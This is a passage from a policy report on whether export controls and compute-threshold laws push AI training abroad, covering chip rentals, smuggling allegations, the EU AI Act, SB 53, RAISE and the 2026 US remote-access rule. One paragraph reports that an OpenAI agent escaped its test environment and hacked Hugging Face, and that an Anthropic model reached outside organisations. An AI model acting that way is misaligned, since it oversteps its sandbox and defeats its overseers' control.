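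The deals with published chip counts cover only a small part of this estimate. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech deals come to roughly 133,000 H100 equivalents, or 13% of the median. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million and mainly concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the figure. A second ChinaTalk author separately estimated how much computing China's models would need and reached nearly the same total of 2.8 million. That makes the total more believable but doesn't test how much of it is abroad.

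ChinaTalk's claim that latency probably keeps Chinese companies from using the overseas pool for large-scale training seems mistaken. If all the chips in a run are in one building in Johor, their distance from the engineers in Beijing hardly matters. The million units are spread over many sites, so no single run could use them all, but a run doesn't need that many.

### Data in suitcases

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the most detailed account of a single move. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, which would be about 2,400 chips at the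 usual eight per server. The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including a model's parameters.

Before the trip, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. That preparation was probably a bigger part of M than the flights.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* instead puts 80 terabytes on each drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all. Huang and Lin's wording better fits a total of 80 terabytes, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary size. The total matters because 80 terabytes takes about a week to send over a link of one gigabit a second. The engineers told the reporters that sending the data over the internet could have taken months, which suggests a connection nearer 100 megabits a second.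 They may also have preferred not to use a network that Chinese or foreign officials could watch, though nobody in the article says so.

The developer also changed the company it operated through between trips. It had first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using their chips, and the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A corporate registry document supports this part of the account, and the rest comes from people involved.

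No law appears to have forbidden the arrangement, according to Asia Times's summary of the report. Malaysia's government responded by checking the claims, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). People in the industry told Huang and Lin that developers were taking their data abroad partly because smuggling servers into China had become harder. Stricter enforcement against chip shipments therefore seems to have encouraged companies to run their jobs abroad.

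### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company registered in Singapore, may have been involved in both kinds of move. Grunewald, who writes about chip smuggling and treats the two allegations separately, reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. It was doubtful whether Megaspeed met that condition, since Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral.

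The evidence that Megaspeed also sent chips to China is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed the company importing more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. Its 136,000 chips would draw about 180 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts each. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

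Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, but it didn't say how many it found there. Because chips in a warehouse don't run jobs, 136,000 is an upper limit on the number Megaspeed was renting out, even if Nvidia is right and none went to China.

*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, with the Justice Department leading a criminal inquiry. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. The renting is well documented, but the smuggling remains an allegation, which Megaspeed denies. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling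 Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes a company statement that US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no violations.

Other evidence that chips moved into China doesn't depend on Megaspeed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, caution that such records never match exactly and that the category includes ordinary servers. They still estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be around a million chips, well above ChinaTalk's earlier estimate.

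### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers until one solves a puzzle and earns new coins. The machines' combined speed, in guesses per second, is called the hashrate. China had the world's largest share of it until 2021, when the government banned mining in June and followed with a wider ban on cryptocurrency in September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks each country's share of Bitcoin's hashrate, the computing power used to mine it. In its monthly figures, as reported by Forkast, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, when the United States led, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. In September China was back at 30.47 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) a second. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the United States 37.84% of the total and China 21.11% by January 2022, and describes a sudden rise in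 covert mining.

It is unlikely that mining in China stopped altogether and then recovered within a month. Reaching 30.47 exahashes a second would take about 300,000 machines at 100 trillion guesses a second each, about what a good machine managed at the time, and that many would be hard to install in secret in a few weeks. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* offers a better explanation, that miners in China seem to have connected through foreign proxies until they thought it was safe to stop using them. The Cambridge data would have missed these miners because the data come from mining pools, groups of miners that share their rewards, which report where their members appear to be.

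The growth in other countries' shares is also hard to interpret, because one country's share rises when another's falls. If a country with 40% of all machines switches them off, a country with 20% rises to 33% without adding any. Some machines did leave China, but Cambridge's percentages don't distinguish them from new machines that American miners bought.

China's ban did not end Bitcoin mining there, even though the government could inspect every building on its territory. Four years after the ban, the mining company Luxor estimated that China had 14.06% of the global hashrate, third behind the United States and Russia, according to Bitcoin News. China's 145 exahashes a second were nearly five times Cambridge's figure for September 2021, though newer machines are faster and Luxor's method may differ from Cambridge's.

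Mining should be easier to relocate than AI training. A mining machine works on an 80-byte header and needs a new one only every so often, so it has no training text to copy and hardly uses its network connection. Each machine works independently, so those already installed can earn money while the rest are being shipped. A shed with cheap power and large fans is often good enough. A training cluster needs fast links between all its chips, denser power and cooling, and engineers who can make the whole system work. ChinaTalk doubts that many of the AI chips smuggled into China are very useful in large clusters, partly because Nvidia won't service them.

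The Chinese AI developers didn't have to move any hardware because they could rent machines that were already running, whereas a miner who wanted to keep using a machine after the ban had to ship it or hide it. In that respect AI work was easier to move than mining, even though its machines are more complicated.

### Companies that stayed or complied

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer that stayed. According to the Financial Times' sources, in late 2025 it was training its models in China, with help from Huawei engineers at its headquarters, on a large stock of Nvidia chips that it had built up before the bans. Its R was smaller than its competitors' because it already had chips at home, but an ageing stock of chips becomes less useful every year.

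Nvidia complied by designing chips for China that met each new limit. ChinaTalk counts sales of about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The A800 and H800 had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the chips they replaced, because Nvidia could comply with the 2022 rule by reducing network speed instead. When a rule depends on a measured quantity, a company may find it cheaper to change that quantity than to move computing.

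According to The Decoder, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 gave up its Chinese holdings because it wanted to keep using Nvidia chips and bring in Microsoft as a $1.5 billion investor. G42 was outside US territory and could have kept the holdings, but it needed chips that only American companies sold. It accepted US terms because it depended on American suppliers, which gave the US more influence over it than its location did.

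Suppliers have also withdrawn from markets. Nanos and colleagues write that after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, gives a figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. These reports date from the first weeks after the rule, when suppliers would stop shipping if they were unsure what it allowed, so some of the business may return.

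The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), published a few days before the rule, describes Chinese developers contacting data centres abroad to reserve machines before it arrived. A predictable rule can therefore cause some of the movement it is meant to prevent.

### What the cases leave unmeasured

We can't tell from the number of reported moves what fraction of companies move when a rule changes, because some cases get much more press coverage than others. Journalists had good reason to write about engineers with suitcases full of hard drives, and little reason to write about a developer that filed a form and carried on. Megaspeed drew far more attention after personal news that had no bearing on where the chips were.

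The cases are better evidence about speed. The developer Huang and Lin describe needed about two months to prepare to use servers that were already in place. Building new capacity took longer, but investors were willing to pay for it. One investor told Huang and Lin that he had put $5 million into a fund that leased AI servers in Malaysia, after its manager urged him to act before the rules tightened. When a rule cuts a developer off from the best chips at home and someone abroad is free to rent them out, some work can move abroad within months and much more within a year or two.

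All of these rules were bans or close to it. None of the companies described here moved to avoid a milder rule, such as a duty to report training runs, which might cost a large developer a few million dollars a year. To measure the effect of such a duty, researchers would need to know where companies ran their large jobs before and after it took effect. Cloud providers have those records but don't publish them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

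## Compute thresholds and developer reporting: what the legal texts attach to

A duty to report a training run gives a developer a reason to move the run only if moving it would end the duty. Most laws that set such duties tie them to the finished model, the market where it is sold, or the company that trained it, none of which depends on where the chips are. The main exceptions are copyright and data-protection law, which predate compute thresholds.

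### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose AI models, a class that includes the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put a model in this class if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

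The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which is risk serious enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The developer must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it. Covenant-72B, the decentralised run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, falls under the first level. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used fifty times the compute of the second threshold.

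A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

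These rules apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is established (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer does this when it first offers the model there through an online interface, a cloud service, an app or a download. Under the guidelines, internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market.

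Whether the Act applies does not depend on where a model is trained. It covers a training run in Malaysia if the model goes on sale in Paris, but not a run in Frankfurt if the developer offers the model only in Asia.

Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. That exemption is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training is complete. The guidelines partly resolve this by applying the early notification duty to developers who are training "with a view to" selling in the EU.

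The exemption came into dispute in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. If the exemption applies to them, a developer can do a good deal of risky work before release, in any country, without coming under the Act.

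The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted it updated and that tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission had already planned a review for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The EU amended the Act in July, mostly to simplify it and delay other duties, but the threshold is still 10^25 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

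### California, New York and the lapsed federal rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The law's definition of catastrophe includes contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or to $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

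SB 53 defines the developers it covers by compute and revenue, without regard to where they train or sell their models. California's power over a developer in another state or country therefore depends on general US law about when a state can regulate outsiders. A company that does business in California would find it hard to argue that the state lacks that power.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers first used a test based on training cost, then replaced it with California's definitions. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the Act covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. Training in New York can therefore bring a developer under the Act, but training elsewhere doesn't exempt a model that is deployed or operated there. A training run that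 used a data centre near Buffalo would be covered even if nobody in New York could use the model.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Trigger | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (10^23 for basic duties) | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Placing the model on the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, send in risk assessments, report incidents | Having trained such a model | $1 million per violation |
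| RAISE Act | The same | File disclosures, publish risk documents, report incidents | Developing, deploying or operating the model in New York | $1 million, then $3 million |
| 2023 federal order (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster of 10^20 FLOP a second | Report runs, security measures and test results | Being a US company, under the proposed rule | Rule never final |

The state penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, which notes that New York originally planned fines ten times higher.

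Through the October 2023 federal order in the last row, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large training runs and on clusters within a single data centre. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed rule in 2024, which would have covered people in the United States, US citizens, and US companies, including their foreign branches. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalised the rule.

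Since then, federal politicians have mostly tried to override state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. An order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress would have to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiators' plans in September to override state laws and let the federal government block a model's release. Congress had passed neither by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard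 is possible.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Such commitments apply wherever a company trains its models, but only to the companies that made them.

### One training run in three places

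Suppose a US developer with several billion dollars in revenue plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American threshold. At the rate Reflection achieved with Beam, the run would take 50,000 chips about three months and cost about $216 million at two dollars per chip-hour. The developer can run it in Texas, in Malaysia, or on chips split evenly between the two, and will then sell the model in California, New York and the EU.

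| Rule | Texas | Malaysia | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| SB 53 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| 2023 federal order, report on the run | Would have applied | Would have applied | Would have applied |
| 2023 federal order, report on the cluster | Would have applied | Only if a US company held the cluster | Probably not |
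| Copyright in the training text | US law | Malaysian law | Both |

The first three rows are the same in every column because the developer, the model and the customers are the same. Splitting the run doesn't avoid the state laws either. Each half comes to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, but both state laws count the computing that went into the model, wherever it happened. The threshold laws therefore add nothing to R in the inequality G + R > M, and they give the developer no reason to accept the costs and theft risks of training abroad.

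Unlike the order's report on training runs, its cluster report depended on how much computing capacity a developer had in one building. A recent Nvidia chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so 50,000 of them reach about 1.2 × 10^20, just over the order's reporting threshold for clusters. A developer could have avoided the cluster report by splitting those chips between two buildings, even two in Texas, because each half would reach only about 6 × 10^19. The developer would still have had to report the training run.

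The developer can avoid its EU duties only by staying out of the EU market, which under the guidelines means excluding distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". For most large companies, the lost revenue would far exceed the cost of the paperwork. Leaving California's market would help less, because SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model, and a company headquartered in San Francisco would remain under the state's jurisdiction whatever it sold.

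New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is less than half a percent of what the run cost. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, nearly three times the cost of the run.

### A developer outside both markets

Suppose a developer with no staff, offices or bank accounts in the United States or the EU trains the same model in its home country.

If the developer publishes the weights, the AI Act applies on paper. Under the guidelines, the first upload to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, even free of charge, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. Smaller open models are exempt from some documentation duties and from the need for an EU representative, but models with systemic risk are not. This developer would therefore have to submit a notification, appoint a representative, run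 safety tests and meet the other duties for systemic-risk models.

If the provider ignores all of this, the Commission has few ways to enforce it. It can fine the provider but may find nothing to collect the fine from, and it can order the model off the market but cannot recall copies already downloaded. The company hosting the repository is not the provider under the guidelines.

The guidelines give regulators another route, through European companies that use the model. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU in its terms, a European company that builds the model into a product becomes the provider and takes on the duties itself. It would have to assess the model without having seen its training, which it might find too expensive. The Act could then keep the model out of commercial products in Europe, though people could still run it on their own computers.

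The American state laws would reach this developer even less. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers above its revenue threshold, and a New York prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a download in Brooklyn counts as deployment by a company that has never operated there.

If the developer sells only in countries without such laws and keeps its weights private, none of these duties applies. A regulator who wants to influence the developer must then act through something it needs from others, usually chips or rented computing.

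### How regulators count the total

The EU guidelines give the fullest account of what counts towards a threshold. A developer may estimate the total in two ways. The first uses the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The second uses the model, and the guidelines suggest it for some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter works on every token:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

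A developer may use any method to estimate compute if it believes the method is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

Beam uses only about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters to process each token, so the second formula is accurate for Beam only if it uses the smaller number.

| Way of counting Beam | Result in FLOP |
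|---|---|
| Pretraining, active parameters (Reflection's count) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining, all parameters | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining, from chips and time at 50% utilisation | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Reflection's count plus reinforcement learning at the same rate per chip | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The second row is clearly a mistake for this kind of model. The third assumes that a GB300 chip is about as fast as a B200 and uses the 50% utilisation from the Commission's own worked examples. Reflection's count implies that actual utilisation was closer to 11%. Three of the four results exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the soundest estimate of pretraining does not.

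The figure in the last row depends partly on which computing the law counts. The EU's total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and any other computing that adds to the model's capabilities before release. It also includes computing used to generate private synthetic training text, even text the developer discards. The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but these seem to belong in the total for the same reason. Generating them occupied about four fifths of the chips in that stage of Beam's training. Chips that generate text usually do fewer operations an hour than chips that train, so the figure in the last row is probably too high, and Beam probably stays below the threshold.

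California also counts compute from the original run and from later fine-tuning and modification, explicitly including reinforcement learning. Neither California nor New York gives developers instructions nearly as detailed as the EU's, although the New York law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

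Some computing stays out of the EU total:

- evaluations and safety tests
- failed experiments and exploratory research
- training a separate model that scores the main model's answers
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, a method called distillation

None of these laws counts the computing a model uses to answer customers, so a developer can get better answers from a model below the threshold by letting it reason for longer on each question. Inference would be a poor basis for a threshold anyway, because it is the kind of AI work that moves most easily between jurisdictions.

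The exclusion for distillation is a bigger gap. A company could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it out of the EU and use it to train a small model for sale there. The small model's total would include the compute the parent used to generate training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. New York's original text covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq, but the final version follows California's definitions. California's law would still cover the parent, whether or not it was released. In the EU, the Commission could designate the small model based on its capabilities or reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

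### When several firms share the training

A developer gets no regulatory advantage under the AI Act by hiring other companies to do part of the training. The guidelines treat work done on the developer's behalf as part of the same model, and a company that sells a model under its own name is the provider even if someone else built it. For a collaborative project, the provider is usually the coordinator. In a run like Covenant-72B, regulators would look first to the organisers, wherever the participants' chips were.

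Under the guidelines, an independent company that modifies a finished model becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and releases it. An unrelated company then trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, but the first company's training was below the threshold and the second company used less than a third of the original compute. If the second company had used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would become the provider and would have to count the original training too, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

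This gap is narrow for one modifier, because the total can't exceed the threshold by more than a third. A chain of unrelated modifiers could exceed it by more, though the Commission would probably ask whether they were really unrelated.

California's definition may leave a wider gap. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Two unrelated companies that each contributed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to a joint model could argue that neither is a frontier developer. No court has ruled on this, and companies that share a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would normally sign a contract that makes one of them responsible.

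### Copyright stays where the copying happens

A country's copyright law covers copying within its borders. Training a model involves copying the training material, so where the run takes place determines which country's law covers that copying, as *Getty Images v Stability AI* showed.

Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. Stability is based in London, and people in Britain could use the model. But there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial in 2025.

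Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, arguing that the model itself was one. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing article, but it rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademark appearing in some generated images. It later obtained permission to appeal on the import question.

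Neither Stability's nationality nor its British customers brought the training under British copyright law. Of the four moves, sending the job abroad was enough to avoid that law, but Stability still faced a copyright suit from Getty in the United States.

A week later, a court in Munich took a different view of models. In German music-rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI, it held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. If that reasoning prevails, a model could create a copyright problem in Germany wherever it was trained. The reasoning would help only owners whose works a model can reproduce closely.

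The AI Act takes a third approach, attaching copyright duties to the sale of a model in the EU. Every developer that sells a general-purpose model there must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from automated text and data mining. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that this applies regardless of where the training took place. A developer that sells a model in the EU after training it in Texas on a French newspaper that had opted out could therefore break the AI Act without breaking French copyright law.

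It is uncertain how far this reaches. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself, and the article requires only a policy, not that every copy be lawful under EU law. The Commission enforces the article, so the newspaper could not use it to sue for infringement. Still, a fine of up to 3% of turnover makes the location of training matter less for a company that wants European customers.

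### Data that may not leave

Data-residency rules restrict moving data, and so can stop a job from moving. India's central bank requires payment companies to store payment records only in India, although they may process them abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data go to countries whose protection the Commission has judged adequate. Transfers to other countries require safeguards such as standard contract terms. Breaking the GDPR's transfer rules can bring a fine of 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the 3% that the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. Chinese rules, as described earlier, keep some training on clients' data in China.

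In the inequality, these laws raise M, the cost of moving, much more for some jobs than for others. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records may have to do so in its home jurisdiction. A developer that pretrains on public web text faces fewer obstacles, though such text also contains personal data.

Methods like DiLoCo, in which training sites exchange only parameter updates, make data residency rules easier to satisfy. A bank could keep its records in Frankfurt while contributing to a model that also trains in Virginia. But parameters can carry traces of the data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. So whether a parameter update counts as a transfer of personal data would depend on what someone could extract from it.

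### Checking a run that happened abroad

Laws that apply to a model across borders are only as effective as a regulator's ability to find out what happened abroad. The Commission cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent, and it relies on the developer's own estimate of the compute. Because that estimate is allowed some error, a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and passed the threshold.

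A regulator would depend on the developer's records even for a run in Texas or Bavaria, so training abroad adds less difficulty than it first appears. Regulators need the logs, the bills and access to the people who ran the job, and they can order a company to provide these if it wants to sell in the regulated market. On-chip measurement and cloud companies' records could give regulators a check that doesn't depend on the developer.

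The EU also has some control over the developer's representative, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years and hand it over on request. A representative who has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Many of the Act's requirements concern the finished model, which officials can test from Brussels. To go unnoticed, a false compute figure would have to match the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the chip rental bills and the accounts of staff, whom SB 53 protects if they come forward.

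Staffing may be the weaker point. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The Office acted quickly, but a request for information only shows whether a company answers.

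The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are the best evidence so far of how this works. According to Bot Mutiny, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but it found them insufficient and asked for more. An American company with European customers can hardly refuse such a request. If a developer without European customers had a similar incident and kept quiet, the AI Office might never learn of it, and could do little if it did.

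## Rules on cloud and data-centre providers, including the US remote access rule of November 2026

When a developer rents chips, the company that owns them has records that a regulator can check against the developer's own account. Many proposals for compute governance therefore put duties on providers, the cloud companies and data-centre operators that rent out chips. A *know-your-customer rule*, an idea borrowed from banking, requires providers to identify their customers and sometimes to report what they do. The United States proposed such a rule for its own cloud companies in 2024. In November 2026 it used export controls to limit how much computing foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies.

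### What a provider can see

To send a bill, a provider has to know who is paying, how many chips they used and for how long. That is enough to work out the most computing the customer could have done:

maximum computing = number of chips × time × peak speed

A recent Nvidia chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1.1 million chip-hours, or about $2.2 million at two dollars an hour. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve both figures, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would multiply them by ten. A provider looking for runs of this size can ignore every customer who spends less, which leaves few to check.

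A provider can also get some idea of what kind of job is running, without opening any files, from the power the machines draw and the traffic between them. Pretraining keeps the chips busy day and night, and they exchange data at every step. Chat inference rises and falls over its users' day. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, since about four fifths of the chips in that stage of Reflection's Beam run were doing inference. A customer could also disguise a job by adding pointless work, if it were willing to pay for the wasted chip-hours. A provider can use these patterns to decide which customers to question, but they are weak proof of what a customer is running.

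A provider cannot see what a customer does elsewhere. If a developer splits a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP equally between two cloud companies, each provider sees only half, and only a government that receives reports from both can add up the total. A provider that sells through a reseller may not know who the user is.

Governments still like to work through providers because there are far fewer providers than customers, and because cutting off a customer takes a provider minutes, while taking back a chip that someone has bought is harder. Customers would lose some confidentiality under a duty to report, because officials would learn of a company's plans before its competitors or the public did. Customers would have to trust the officials to keep those plans secret.

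### The 2024 proposal and the gap it left

In January 2024 BIS, the US export-control agency, proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to keep each customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's order could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. That reporting duty rested on the federal order of October 2023, and BIS had not made the rule final when the order ended.

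Such a rule would have given ordinary foreign customers little reason to leave. If a check cost $5,000, an invented but generous figure, it would add about 0.2% to a $2.2 million rental. The customers with a reason to leave were those that could not pass the check or did not want Washington to know about them. They could have gone to a cloud company with no American ties, and moving would have cost them little if that company had enough free chips. The customers that the rule was meant to reveal would then move from providers in strict countries to providers in lax ones.

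One way to avoid this is to attach the duty to the chips, since providers everywhere want the same ones. The United States has done so case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the Trump administration made know-your-customer checks a condition of some export licences. For example, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it approved large sales to Middle Eastern countries. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain chips to China. The buyer must screen remote users and keep out prohibited parties, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive of that product.

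None of this covered an ordinary rental in a third country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they needed a licence to buy. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) clarified that a firm with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive the chips wherever it operates. That requirement dated from November 2023 and covered the chips themselves, not time rented on them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the guidance did not by itself oblige genuine data-centre operators to stop using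 chips they already had.

Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to export-controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Gear Live, and the Senate version was still waiting for a vote in the summer. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists its sponsors as the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, and predicts that cloud companies will face more checks on foreign customers. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says the bill would probably slow adversaries' military development but also hold back AI development in the United States.

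### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applied immediately while the public could still comment until 19 January 2027. It contains two licence requirements that work very differently.

The *rental limit* depends on where a data centre's customers are headquartered. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located, and it covers indirect access through a middleman. BIS decides on licences case by case.

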